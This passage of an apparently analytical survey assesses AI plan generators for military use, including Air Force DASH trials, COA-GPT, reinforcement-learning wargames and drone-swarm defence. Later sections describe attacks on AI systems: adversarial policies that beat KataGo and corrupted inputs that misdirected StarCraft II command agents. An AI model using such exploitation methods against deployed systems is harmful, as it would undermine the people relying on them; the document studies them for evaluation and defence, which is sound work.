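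The reported success came from a simpler design with two levels, in which learned managers chose the objective areas and scripted units moved and fought. Black and Darken (2025) compared it with a fully scripted side and with a learner that controlled every unit directly. All three played the same scripted opponent on small boards, with six or nine units a side. Each side earned points for holding cities and damaging enemy units, and its score was its own points minus the opponent's. The two-level design averaged 490.0, the fully scripted side −0.9 and the unit-level learner −603.4.

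One likely reason for the gap is credit assignment. A unit-level learner with six units and 20 turns makes up to 120 decisions in a game. With a discount factor of 0.93, a result 120 decisions away keeps less than 0.02% of its weight. A manager makes a new decision only when all its surviving units have reached the previous objective, so far fewer decisions separate its early choices from the end of the game. The scripts also handled movement and shooting, so the manager did not have to learn them.

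These scores provide little evidence about generalisation, because Black and Darken trained five managers, each on a cycle of ten starting positions, and tested each with the same scenario seed and the same scripted opponent. Each manager played 100,000 test games, so its average score is very precise, but the averages ranged from 13 points to 692. All five managers were still improving when training stopped at 10 million steps, so the scores may understate what the design could do with more training.

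Black's full three-level system did much worse. On larger boards, with nine to 27 units a side, it averaged −948.6 over 10,000 random games, while a simple script scored 94.5. At each level, the system switched among several scripted and learned behaviours according to the score it predicted for each. The bottom level seems to have caused most of the poor performance. With a scripted commander and a switching manager, replacing the switching operators with a simple script raised the average from −915.6 to −277.8. The best three-level combination was scripted throughout and scored −8.8, still below the simple script with no hierarchy.

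Black suggests several causes, including learned policies that generalised badly, conflicts between levels, and settings that nobody retuned after joining the parts. These results are from 2024, and later work may have overcome some of the problems. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025) does not settle this, since it may not report a new experiment. Its preprint listing notes substantial overlap with earlier text, and the dissertation already contained a chapter on the two-level design.

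Later designs keep the same division of labour. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned commander chooses which of three lower-level policies each simulated aircraft uses, based on the two nearest opponents and the nearest friendly aircraft. The commander does not steer the aircraft directly.

### When a policy needs retraining

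A trained policy can become wrong without any visible fault when the enemy changes its habits. Suppose the depot's learner trained when a second drone came half the time, so it learned to fire one interceptor and save the other. If second drones become rare enough that firing both is better, the policy will still fire one, because its estimates reflect the enemy's old behavior. A planner with an explicit forward model would need only a new value for p, provided that someone noticed the change.

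Changes in the forces can be harder to handle. Palmas's network has inputs for exactly 50 drones and outputs for four effectors. It can work with fewer drones, since it already deals with destroyed ones, but a fifth effector would need a new output and more training. Asher and colleagues point out that most simulations keep a team's capabilities and membership fixed, so learners get no practice with changes in either.

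New terrain raises a similar problem. One remedy is to give each unit a fixed-size view centred on itself, so the same policy can run on a map of any size. Black describes an earlier thesis by Rood that tried this in Atlatl. Units with the local view levelled off at about 20 reward points, compared with 140 for units that saw the whole map, though the latter had to be retrained for each map size.

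The policy in Palmas's study learned to serve a fixed set of aims. The values of the three zones shaped the reward during training, but they are not inputs to the policy. If a commander decided that the least valuable zone now mattered most, perhaps because a hospital had moved there, the policy would keep protecting the zone that was most valuable in training. The hand-written rule and the weapon-target formula would each need one changed number. Designers can let the policy respond to such changes by making the values an input and varying them in training, but this makes the problem larger to learn.

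Reusing parts of a hierarchy might reduce the need for retraining. *Smart Commander* (2026), which deals with aircraft fleet maintenance rather than combat, claims that its trained lower levels can serve new missions and different fleets. Black's results are a reason not to assume this. One of his learned operators scored 144.5 on the small boards used for training, better than any of the ten other behaviours he tested there. On the large boards, the combination of this operator with a scripted commander and manager scored −1,699.3, the worst result in the final experiment. The training boards were meant to resemble the areas the operator would be assigned in the full game, but evidently they were not similar enough.

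Moving from simulation to reality is a larger change of the same kind. Palmas trained and tested the policy with the same sensor errors and the same chance of hitting a drone at a given miss distance. Both will be different with real equipment, and they may also change with weather or jamming. Palmas lists adaptation to such differences, decoys and field trials as future work.

Palmas cites work by Batra and colleagues in which policies trained in simulation flew real quadrotors without further training. Engineers can repeat a flight test as often as they like and correct the simulator when it is wrong. They can also test parts of a strike planner in exercises, but no exercise can reproduce an unfamiliar enemy's decisions in a real war.

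### What human plans could add

A learner can also use imitation learning, in which it trains on situations paired with the choices people made until it makes similar choices. This gives reinforcement learning a better starting point than random moves. Corbett found reinforcement learning alone prohibitively slow for generating plans in AGAMOTTO and reports that combining it with imitation shows promise.

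Human plans may also include useful practices that nobody wrote into the reward, such as keeping a reserve or leaving a route open for the wounded. A learner that copied those plans would pick up these practices but have no record of the reasons for them. Further training on a reward that ignores the practices could then remove them.

Black reviews one encouraging experiment from an online battle game, *King of Glory*. Agents learned broad strategy by imitating human examples and detailed moves by reinforcement learning. They won every match against an entry-level computer opponent, while agents trained by reinforcement learning alone won 22%. The two sets of agents differed in their use of hierarchy as well as imitation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the human examples contributed.

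A learner that imitates people copies their mistakes, and it has little guidance once it drifts into a situation that none of the examples cover. Black and Darken hope that reinforcement learning will suggest plans that officers with similar training and careers would overlook, and a learner that stays close to those officers' plans loses some of that benefit. Staffs have also had few chances to plan against AI forces, so most available human plans were probably made for human enemies.

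## What tests of AI plan generators have measured

In the best-known military tests of plan generators, the organisers compared software with trained staff, and the most quoted results concern speed. A fast planner can still produce bad plans, so it helps to separate five properties:

- Speed is how long the planner takes to produce a plan.
- The number of options is how many plans it offers for one problem.
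- Viability is whether evaluators judge a plan executable and tactically valid.
- Quality against an opponent is how well the plan does once the other side acts.
- Success in real operations is whether the plan achieves the commander's aim in a war.

A plan can be viable without being effective. In the harbour case, evaluators could reasonably judge both strike options viable, even if only one would keep the harbour open all week. They can't tell which one from the plans alone, because that depends on what the opponent does.

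A planner can produce a higher share of viable options than a staff but a lower share of successful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97% of the planner's options are viable and 30% of those succeed, while 48% of the staff's options are viable and 70% of those succeed. If nonviable plans always fail, about 29% of the planner's options succeed, compared with about 34% of the staff's.

Most of the public results come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these two-week events, software teams build planning tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try the tools. A follow-up called MASH linked several tools. The US Army Research Laboratory tested COA-GPT, which uses a language model. None of these tests measured success in real operations. The table shows which properties have published results.

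| Test | Method | Speed | Number of options | Viability | Quality against an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT, 2024 | Language model | Yes | No | No | Yes, against a script |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes | Yes | Only relative to humans | No |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes | Yes | Relative to humans, with a rate for one tool | No |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Undisclosed | Yes | No figure | Yes, for the best tool | No |
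| MASH, May 2026 | Undisclosed | One operator's account | No figure | No figure | No |

### DASH-2 and the 400-fold speed-up

DASH-1 dealt with an early step, deciding which actions, from attack to rescue, are possible, permissible and desirable. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that battle managers worked through a scenario without the new software, then a similar one with it. Their average decision time fell seven-fold. Some of that could have come from practice, since the run with the software always came second. Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and her articles are the official accounts of the series.

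DASH-2 tested software for "match effectors", the Air Force's term for matching weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes 45-minute simulated battles between a blue and a red side. When an order to deal with a target arrived, the software returned a ranked list of options, often with reasons. One option might combine weapons on two aircraft with an intelligence aircraft and a data link. The options also included Army, Navy, space and cyber systems that some of the battle managers had never trained to use.

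The claim of a 400-fold speed-up comes from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme behind the tests, told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. That works out to about 320 seconds per plan for the staff and 0.8 seconds for the software, a 400-fold difference.

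That figure compares how many plans each side produced per unit of time. A commander waiting for the whole set would get it 120 times sooner (960 divided by 8), and the factor rises to 400 only because the software's set was larger. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme's team, told DefenseScoop that recommendations arrived 16 times faster and that there were 30 times as many solutions. Ten plans is only 3.3 times as many as three, so the two officers must have been counting different things or describing different runs.

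Part of the gap may come from what was counted as a "solution." Ohlund said that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Many were probably small variations on the same idea, and a person would still have to review them.

In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley wrote that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. An expert would recognise the mistake, but the plan could look fine to anyone who didn't check the forecast.

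Both accounts can be true, because people make mistakes too. The Air Force has not published the human error rate in DASH-2, so "on par" could mean that both did well or both did poorly. The only absolute figure is for one company's tool, which gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time. Ohlund estimated that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%, but neither he nor Henley described a second run with the corrected software.

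A planner can keep a large speed advantage even with errors at this rate. If 70% of the plans in Claude's example were viable, the software would take about 1.1 seconds per viable plan, which is still 280 times faster than the staff even if every staff plan were viable.

Claude blamed the errors on the two weeks developers had to write the software, and expected later versions to do better. That is plausible for the cloud example, since a programmer can add a rule about sensors and weather. Later versions are less likely to fix errors caused by factors nobody has thought to include.

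### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

DASH-3 required complete courses of action. Seven teams again built the software, and the human planners came from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating an odd radio signal and protecting a disabled ship, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*.

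Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options met the same standard. The reported human result is a reason not to treat staff work as error-free. The reliability of the 97% figure depends on who judged the plans, how many they judged and how the Air Force chose the system it reported.

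Breaking Defense attributes the evaluation to the Air Force, which was also running the programme. Neither account names the evaluators, gives their criteria or mentions whether they knew which plans came from software. The criteria could matter a lot, because if the evaluators failed every plan that left out a tanker or a data link, hurried people would often fail for omissions they could have fixed in a minute. A participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", which suggests that even plans worth using needed more work.

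The Air Force did not publish the number of plans, so a score of 97% could mean 29 out of 30 or 291 out of 300. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 99% in the first case, and from about 94% to 98% in the second. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the AI and human scores unless the human sample was very small. Even a large number of plans would be weaker evidence if they all came from a few similar problems.

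The 97% score is for one company's tool. Ohlund called it "best in machine-class", and he and Henley gave no scores for the others. The Air Force appears to have picked the tool after seeing the results, which tends to inflate the winner's score. If seven equally good tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time, and evaluators checked 30 plans from each, the highest score would average about 93%. An effect of this size could not explain the whole difference between 48% and 97%, but evaluators would need a new set of problems to find the winning tool's real rate.

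The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best tool against people in general. Comparing averages, or the best tool with the best human crew, would be fairer. The published figures support the claim that one tool beat these participants on these problems, but they don't show how a typical tool did.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the conditions were hard on the human participants. They had about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand and were deliberately put under time pressure, with one hour to solve the problems. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The test used unclassified approximations of the networks and data they knew from work. The software received the same briefing, but the company behind the 97% tool had put all the data into a consistent format and translated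 the written guidance for it, so that tool's result also reflects a good deal of human preparation.

This suggests that experienced planners working with their usual systems would do better than 48%. The comparison still has some value, because a real war would also put tired people in front of unfamiliar problems. A war might also leave no time to clean up the data.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as airfield closures. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 was one whose sensor did not suit the weather. DASH-3 may not have tested for that kind of mistake, so its 97% result does not show that developers had solved the problem.

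Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Neither his account nor Henley's includes results from carrying out the plans against the simulated enemy, so DASH-3 provides evidence about the plans' viability but only weak evidence about their effectiveness.

The Air Force asked DefenseScoop not to name the companies in DASH-2, and its report on DASH-3 didn't name them either. The published accounts don't explain how the companies' tools worked. Ohlund's remarks about guarding against invented answers from large language models suggest that some DASH-3 tools may have used such models, but the winning tool could equally have used search, a learned policy, fixed rules or a mixture.

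### Results from 2026

In May 2026, MASH linked tools that recommended what to do about a target, matched weapons or other assets to that action, and added the support needed to carry it out. Different companies supplied the tools in each simulation, and one tool's mistake could pass to the next. The Air Force has not published how often the whole chain of tools got a task right.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said data analysis was still under way and early trends resembled those in the earlier tests. The only figure came from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one task the week before, and completed five or six in that time with the software. The team had also had another week's practice by then.

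Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes the participants as expert evaluators who gave immediate feedback to developers sitting behind them, and reports that the plans improved markedly during the second week. Such feedback is a sensible way to improve software, but it makes the exercise a weaker measurement, because the tools may have become suited to the people and scenarios in the room. Tests with outside evaluators and unseen problems could show whether the improvement carried over.

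Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, covers another DASH, held in July 2026, in which the rules of engagement changed during the simulation. Ohlund told Henley that the experiment focused on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, and on ambiguous problems without a perfect answer. This focus could lead to tests of plans against an opponent who responds. The article gives no figures for speed, viability or the results of the plans.

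### COA-GPT against reinforcement learning

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, measured how plans performed against an opposing force. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and short extracts from military doctrine. The model produced a plan with one command for each unit. They ran the plan in a modified version of StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective.

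The comparison agents were trained by reinforcement learning, some of them starting from a single human demonstration. Their results came from an earlier paper that Goecks and Waytowich co-authored. A side scored 10 points for each of its units that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each of its units that retreated over a bridge or was destroyed.

On average, the plans COA-GPT generated from text alone scored higher than every reinforcement learning agent. A version that also received a map image did about as well as the agents. Scores rose after two rounds of human feedback, and the best version came within 3.4% of an expert who had played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. The feedback was the same two instructions each time, about which units to send where, so some of the improvement came from a person's tactical ideas, which the language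 model turned into commands.

COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods and destroyed about as many enemy units, so its extra points must have come largely from getting units across bridges. A commander who cared more about casualties might have preferred one of the lower-scoring agents. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT lost more units because it gave all its commands at the start, whereas the agents and the expert could adjust throughout the battle.

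The 50 simulations of each version of COA-GPT are closer to five independent results than to 50. Each version produced five plans, and Goecks and Waytowich ran each plan ten times. They note that the game is mostly deterministic and attribute the variation to differences between plans.

Goecks and Waytowich also contrast the seconds COA-GPT needs to generate a plan with the 112,000 simulated battles needed to train the strongest reinforcement learning agent. This compares the time to use one system with the time to train another, and OpenAI had to train GPT-4 Turbo too. It is reasonable to expect that the language model's real advantage would be moving to a new mission without retraining, but the experiment used only one map and one mission, so it did not test this.

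These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and the learning algorithm behind the agents dates from 2016, so the comparison is weak evidence of which approach would win today. The opponent was also a very simple script that moved most enemy units to fixed defensive positions, where they fired at anything in range, and sent one air unit on a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich list a more realistic enemy as future work, so any conclusion about how COA-GPT would perform against an AI force is an inference.

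The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. By then it was a testbed whose components researchers could swap, and leaders could direct its AI agents by drawing on a shared map. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) states that such a platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The article appeared while the exercise was still running and contains no results on speed, viability or outcomes. The 2024 scores come from an older version doing a different task, so they can't substitute for the missing results.

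### Testing against an opponent without expert judges

*AdvPlan-Bench* (2026) has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to DASH. It tests plan generators against a synthetic opponent that samples possible replies to find good ones, which made the opponent tougher. The candidate plans were also varied. But no military experts have validated the benchmark, so a planner could do well with a plan that an experienced officer would reject at once. The benchmark has not yet tested live language models or learned policies, and according to its conclusion, nobody should use it for real-world planning.

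A combined test would have independent experts reject plans that nobody could execute, then play the remaining ones against an opponent that responds. It would also need to measure more than who wins. *WARBENCH* (2026), another benchmark, criticises evaluations for relying mostly on measures of tactical success, such as enemy casualties or territory gained, and neglecting legal and ethical limits. The published DASH figures have a similar gap, because the Air Force has not published whether a plan that ignored risk to civilians would have counted as viable. DefenseScoop mentions that risk among the things a battle manager considers in choosing a weapon.

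### Agent Network

The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as the second of seven priority projects in its AI strategy. The project is meant to create a common network of AI agents so that each unit doesn't have to build its own tools. According to MeriTalk, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads it with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The department plans to use it first for military decision-making and "predictive targeting".

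Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". This is what the system is meant to do, and no test supports it. There are no published figures for how long it takes on a given problem, how many options it produces, how many are viable, or how well they work against an opponent.

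The method is also undisclosed. "Agent" usually means software that carries out a series of steps with some independence, often using a language model. The term doesn't show whether Agent Network searches a simulated battle, applies a learned policy or uses a language model to write the options. Edwards reports that the system will undergo testing and operational evaluation, but the Pentagon has not said whether it will publish the results.

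## Planning against an opponent that is also a machine

Few plan generators in published tests have faced an enemy that responds. An opponent run by AI software might respond differently from a script or a human staff. It might react faster, accept losses more readily, make the same mistake in every copy of its software, change its behaviour overnight after an update, or act so regularly that a planner could predict it. Human forces also adapt and fall into routines, so each of these differences needs checking, mostly against evidence from games and simulations.

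### Guarding one of two approaches

A small game shows the value and the danger of predicting an opponent. An attacker can come from the left or the right, and a defender can guard only one side. The defence succeeds if both choose the same side. The attacker has gone left 70% of the time.

A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a particular opponent's strategy. The best response to this attacker is to always guard the left, which succeeds 70% of the time. If the attacker notices and switches to the right, the defence fails every time.

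A *minimax strategy* gives the best result that can be guaranteed whatever the opponent does. Here, the defender tosses a fair coin before each attack and guards one side on heads and the other on tails. This succeeds 50% of the time even if the attacker knows about the coin, as long as the attacker can't see which side is guarded before choosing.

*Exploitability* is how much an opponent can gain by adapting to a fixed policy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, measure it from the minimax result. An attacker gets through half the time against the coin toss, and every time against a guard who never leaves the left. Always guarding left therefore has an exploitability of 50 percentage points, and the coin toss has none. A defender can also favour the left without guarding it every time:

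| Share of the time guarding left | Success against the 70% habit | Success after the attacker adapts | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 62% | 20% | 30 points |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Guarding the left 60% of the time instead of 50% gains the defender four points if the attacker keeps the old habit and loses ten if the attacker has adapted. Favouring the left is therefore worthwhile only if the defender is more than about 71% sure that the habit still holds. The defender can't be that sure from a short record, because an attacker who chose sides by coin toss would still go left in at least seven of ten attacks about one-sixth of the time.

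The even mix is right only because both sides matter equally. If a breach on the left does twice as much damage, the minimax strategy is to guard the left two thirds of the time.

Poker programs face the same choice between safe play and exploiting an opponent's habits. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an agent that trained against both strong and deliberately weak opponents so that it would learn to exploit bad play. A military planner could train in a similar way, but an enemy might fake a habit to draw the guard to the wrong side.

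### Self-play and its blind spots

A battle is far too complicated for anyone to calculate the minimax strategy. A common substitute is *self-play*, in which a learner practises against copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure of freezing one side's policy while the other adapts to it, then swapping roles.

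In the two-approach game, simple self-play can cycle. If the guard starts on the left, the attacker learns to go right, the guard moves right, and the attacker learns to go left again. Each new policy beats the one before it, but neither side gets any better. Fictitious self-play addresses this by training each side against all of its opponent's past strategies. Over a full cycle the attacker has gone left half the time, so neither side has a habit the other can exploit. A prioritised version trains more against the past opponents that are hardest to beat. *AgilePE* (2026), a study of drones chasing and evading each other, warns that simple self-play can cycle or collapse, and that drones trained on scripted opponents usually cope badly with new tactics.

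In theory, idealised self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues tested how close it gets to this in practice with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, an *adversarial policy*, solely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the games.

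An adversarial program that lost to amateurs beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by leading it into blunders that a person would not make. The same approach worked against other superhuman programs that the adversary had never trained against, and human experts learned to use it without a computer.

Either side's planner could likewise beat every ordinary opponent in testing and still lose badly to an enemy that had studied it. Wang and colleagues could query KataGo's network for its move in any position as often as they liked, but an enemy would rarely have such access without a copy of the planner. War also has hidden information and no fixed rules, which could make a planner's weaknesses harder for an enemy to find but also easier to miss in testing.

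*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the fighting game Street Fighter. The researchers froze each policy, trained a fresh challenger against it until the challenger stopped improving, and recorded how often the challenger won. A policy with only single-player training was easier to exploit than almost all policies trained against a varied population of opponents. But the researchers found it hard to produce any policy that resisted exploitation. Tests like this can only set a minimum for exploitability, because a better challenger might find a weakness that the first one missed.

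### How different is a machine opponent?

Software has a large speed advantage when deciding is the slow part, such as in a last-second change of course, and a much smaller one when a force has to move launchers or bring up supplies. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes military wargames in which enemy software directs a drone swarm while friendly software adjusts the air defences in real time. A trained policy can decide almost at once, but a planner that looks ahead, such as the one built around StarWM, may need much longer, and a drone that changes destination still has to fly there. Two fast systems reacting to each other might also escalate a conflict.

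An enemy may be willing to lose more units if they are cheap and carry no crew. A planner that expects the enemy to withdraw after heavy losses could therefore be wrong about an AI force. But not all drones are cheap, and human commanders have often accepted heavy casualties. An enemy with few drones left may be as careful with them as with crewed aircraft.

There is better evidence for shared faults. Suppose a force has 50 drones, and each has a 10% chance of misreading a certain situation. If their mistakes are independent, about five drones will fail, and there is practically no chance that all 50 will. If the drones run identical software and receive the same information, there is a 10% chance that all 50 fail and a 90% chance that none do. The average is five failures in both cases, but with identical software, a plan that relies on the fault will either work very well or not at all.

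*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites a formal argument that when many institutions use the same model, their errors become perfectly correlated. Using different programs doesn't fully solve this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 programs to the same specification, and the programs still had substantial failures in common.

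*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models can agree simply because some questions are hard for all of them. Thick fog could defeat every drone's camera even if their software shared no fault, and it would hinder human pilots too. Officers who learned the same doctrine also make similar mistakes, though probably less similar than those of identical machines, since no two officers are exact copies.

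Updates can make an earlier prediction useless. If a new policy reaches every enemy drone overnight, the defender in the two-approach game has to start counting again. A human army usually can't retrain that quickly, though it can issue a new order in minutes.

An update may also leave the old fault in place. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of newly discovered attacks to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained another adversary that used the same general kind of attack. It won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched very deeply. The researchers note that the defence is easy to explain to novices, so in this case humans adapted better than software did.

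Whether machines are more predictable than people depends a lot on their design. A policy that always takes its highest-rated action does the same thing whenever it sees the same situation. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing would have earned them more. Human players in the same games did differ. But a programmer can make software choose at random with one line of code, and people are usually bad at acting randomly.

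Regular behaviour is also useful only to an opponent that can recognise the pattern. StarWM forecast enemy positions poorly even though it had trained against the same program.

### Drones defending against drones

A planner can allow for a clever opponent without knowing its habits. Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, tested this at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with simulated drones that tried to intercept a swarm before any of it reached a protected site. The baseline planner spread the defenders across the intruders and steered each defender towards its target. The game-theoretic planner looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as the two-approach game, equilibrium play is also minimax play.

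Each planner ran against the same 500 simulated attacks. When the intruders made evasive turns, the baseline stopped all of them an estimated 94.6% of the time and the game-theoretic planner 96.8%, or about 11 more successful defences in 500. When the intruders made no evasive turns, the rates were 95.8% and 96.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The intruders couldn't see the defenders and made evasive turns whose timing and direction the simulation fixed at the start, so they were no more adaptive than Palmas's drones. Allen says the equilibrium was a cautious assumption about the intruders, not a prediction of what they would do. The two planners also steered differently, since the game-theoretic one considered every pairing of defender and intruder and tried to reach a good position for the final approach. Some of the improvement may have come from this better steering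 rather than from assuming a rational enemy.

Allen's results also show that an average interception rate can be misleading. A third planner, which sent each defender to the nearest intruder, intercepted about 80% of the evasive intruders but stopped the whole swarm only 14.6% of the time.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) tested a defence on attackers that moved differently from the ones in the defence's model. The defence intercepted all ten attackers in the run the researchers present as representative. This is encouraging, but a single run is little evidence of how often the defence would fail, and the attackers' movements (some random, some weaving or flanking) don't appear to have been chosen to beat it.

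Vidra and Kanhai made the enemy stronger by letting it choose among more plans. In their synthetic benchmark, the friendly side's win rate fell from 92% to 82% when the enemy generated eight plans and used the highest-scoring one. The friendly side's advantage kept shrinking as the enemy generated up to 16. But the formula scores each side's plan separately, so the enemy would pick the same plan from its list whatever the friendly side did. The test therefore doesn't measure how the friendly side would do against an opponent that adapts.

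### Red Force Response

Red Force Response gives a commander's staff a simulated enemy that looks for ways to beat their plan. The consultancy Frazer-Nash built it for a project of Dstl, Britain's defence research laboratory. Chance, Pender and colleagues presented it at a NATO symposium in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*. The enemy, called Red, learns by reinforcement learning, and the friendly side is called Blue.

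In an air scenario, the trained Red agent won 91% of 200 test campaigns against a stronger Blue force, while a human-written plan for Red won 27%. The comparison favours the agent because it could react to what its units detected, whereas the written plan was probably fixed. The comparison also includes only one person's plan, and other people might have written better ones.

In a coastal scenario run in a more detailed simulator, Red won 85% of the time. Blue followed a fixed course of action, so Red was learning a best response to it. The most successful agent earned rewards for achieving its aims and also for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict, which encouraged it to try unusual moves.

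A high win rate for Red is useful to a Blue commander because it shows that at least one enemy strategy defeats the plan in the simulator. It doesn't show how likely a real enemy is to find that strategy or be willing to use it. Chance and colleagues write that a real Red commander might not accept the risks the agent took. A commander with a force of cheap drones might accept them, but the study didn't test this.

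Training and testing took about 36 hours for the coastal scenario and 16 for the air scenario. If Blue changed its plan in response, the staff might have to wait for Red to train again. Chance and colleagues suggest training a Blue agent against Red in future, which would give both sides an opponent that learns.

### IFPV: a learned opponent for testing plans

*IFPV*, by a team led from Zhengzhou University in China, is one of the few public studies in which plans face an AI force as defined here, though only in simulation. Several language-model agents write the plan. A Pathfinder proposes routes that avoid threats, and an Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, losses and time. A Planner then turns the routes into timed actions for bombers and fighters. A rule-based Validator checks the plan against limits such as ammunition and sends it back if it breaks one.

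The plan then runs in a simulator called ACTS, where the aircraft attack a command centre behind several layers of air defence on a two-dimensional map. They can't deviate from the plan during the mission, but the enemy can respond. A language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on records from the same simulator, predicts where the aircraft will go and chooses the defenders' moves. Its training weighted errors about bombers more heavily than errors about fighters, because the bombers carry out the main attack.

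The study's abstract gives three main figures. The last involves the suppression rate, which is the share of missions that fail, so a higher rate means a tougher opponent.

| Headline figure | Underlying results | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Mission success up 19.4% | 72% to 86% | Relative; 14 percentage points |
| Operational cost down 41.7% | 2.28 to 1.33 aircraft lost per mission | Relative |
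| Suppression up 31.8% | Averages of 66.2% to 71.5% in one set of tests, and 28.9% to 40.0% in another | Unclear; 5.3 points (8%) and about 11 points (39%) |

The first two figures compare the full group of agents with a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. "Operational cost" counts only lost aircraft. Missile launches fell by less, from 12 to 9.8 per mission. The averages in the last row come from the study's detailed results, and neither set yields 31.8%, whether as a relative change or as a difference in percentage points.

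Both improvements in planning were measured against a simple opponent called No_Brain, so the 86% figure is not the success rate against an opponent that predicts and responds. Against the learned opponent, the full system's plans succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the four language models tested.

A learned opponent isn't always harder to beat. When the team trained the opponent without the extra weight on bombers, four of seven test plans did better against it than against No_Brain, the enemy with no learned model. One plan's success rate rose from 62% to 90%. The team suggests that decoys may have misled the learned opponent. GLM-5, a general language model, was an even weaker opponent. Plans did better against it than against No_Brain in five of six comparisons and equally well in the sixth. This result is tentative because some of the GLM-5 figures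 look like averages of only three battles.

The study also compared the simulation's ranking of seven plans with rankings by human experts and by a language model. The experts' ranking differed from the simulation's only in the order of the top two plans. This agreement is encouraging for both methods, but it also suggests that the simulation added little to expert judgement in this case. The language model made larger errors. For example, it ranked one plan fourth that the simulation ranked sixth because the enemy anticipated the plan's route.

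A stronger simulated opponent is a better test because it can expose plans that work only if the enemy is passive. When a plan fails, the staff can examine how the simulated opponent defeated it and judge whether a real enemy could do the same. If the plan survives, they know only that this opponent didn't defeat it. A real AI force may have different sensors and aims, or moves that the simulator doesn't include. *IFPV*'s opponent learned from the same simulator that tests the plans, so any error in the simulator affects both the opponent and the test. Planners who keep revising their plans until they beat one simulated opponent may also end up with plans that work only against that opponent.

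### Disturbed inputs

The Go adversary won with legal moves, but an enemy can also try to corrupt the information a planner receives. In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) measured how much damage this could do to agents directing simulated army units in StarCraft II. They tested two learning algorithms, each in an attacking and a defending scenario.

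Small, deliberate changes to the agents' inputs sharply lowered the typical score in three of the four cases. In the attacking scenario, one agent's aircraft finished with an average of 2% of their health, while the enemy's aircraft finished with 77%. The agent had sent its units to parts of the map where there was no enemy.

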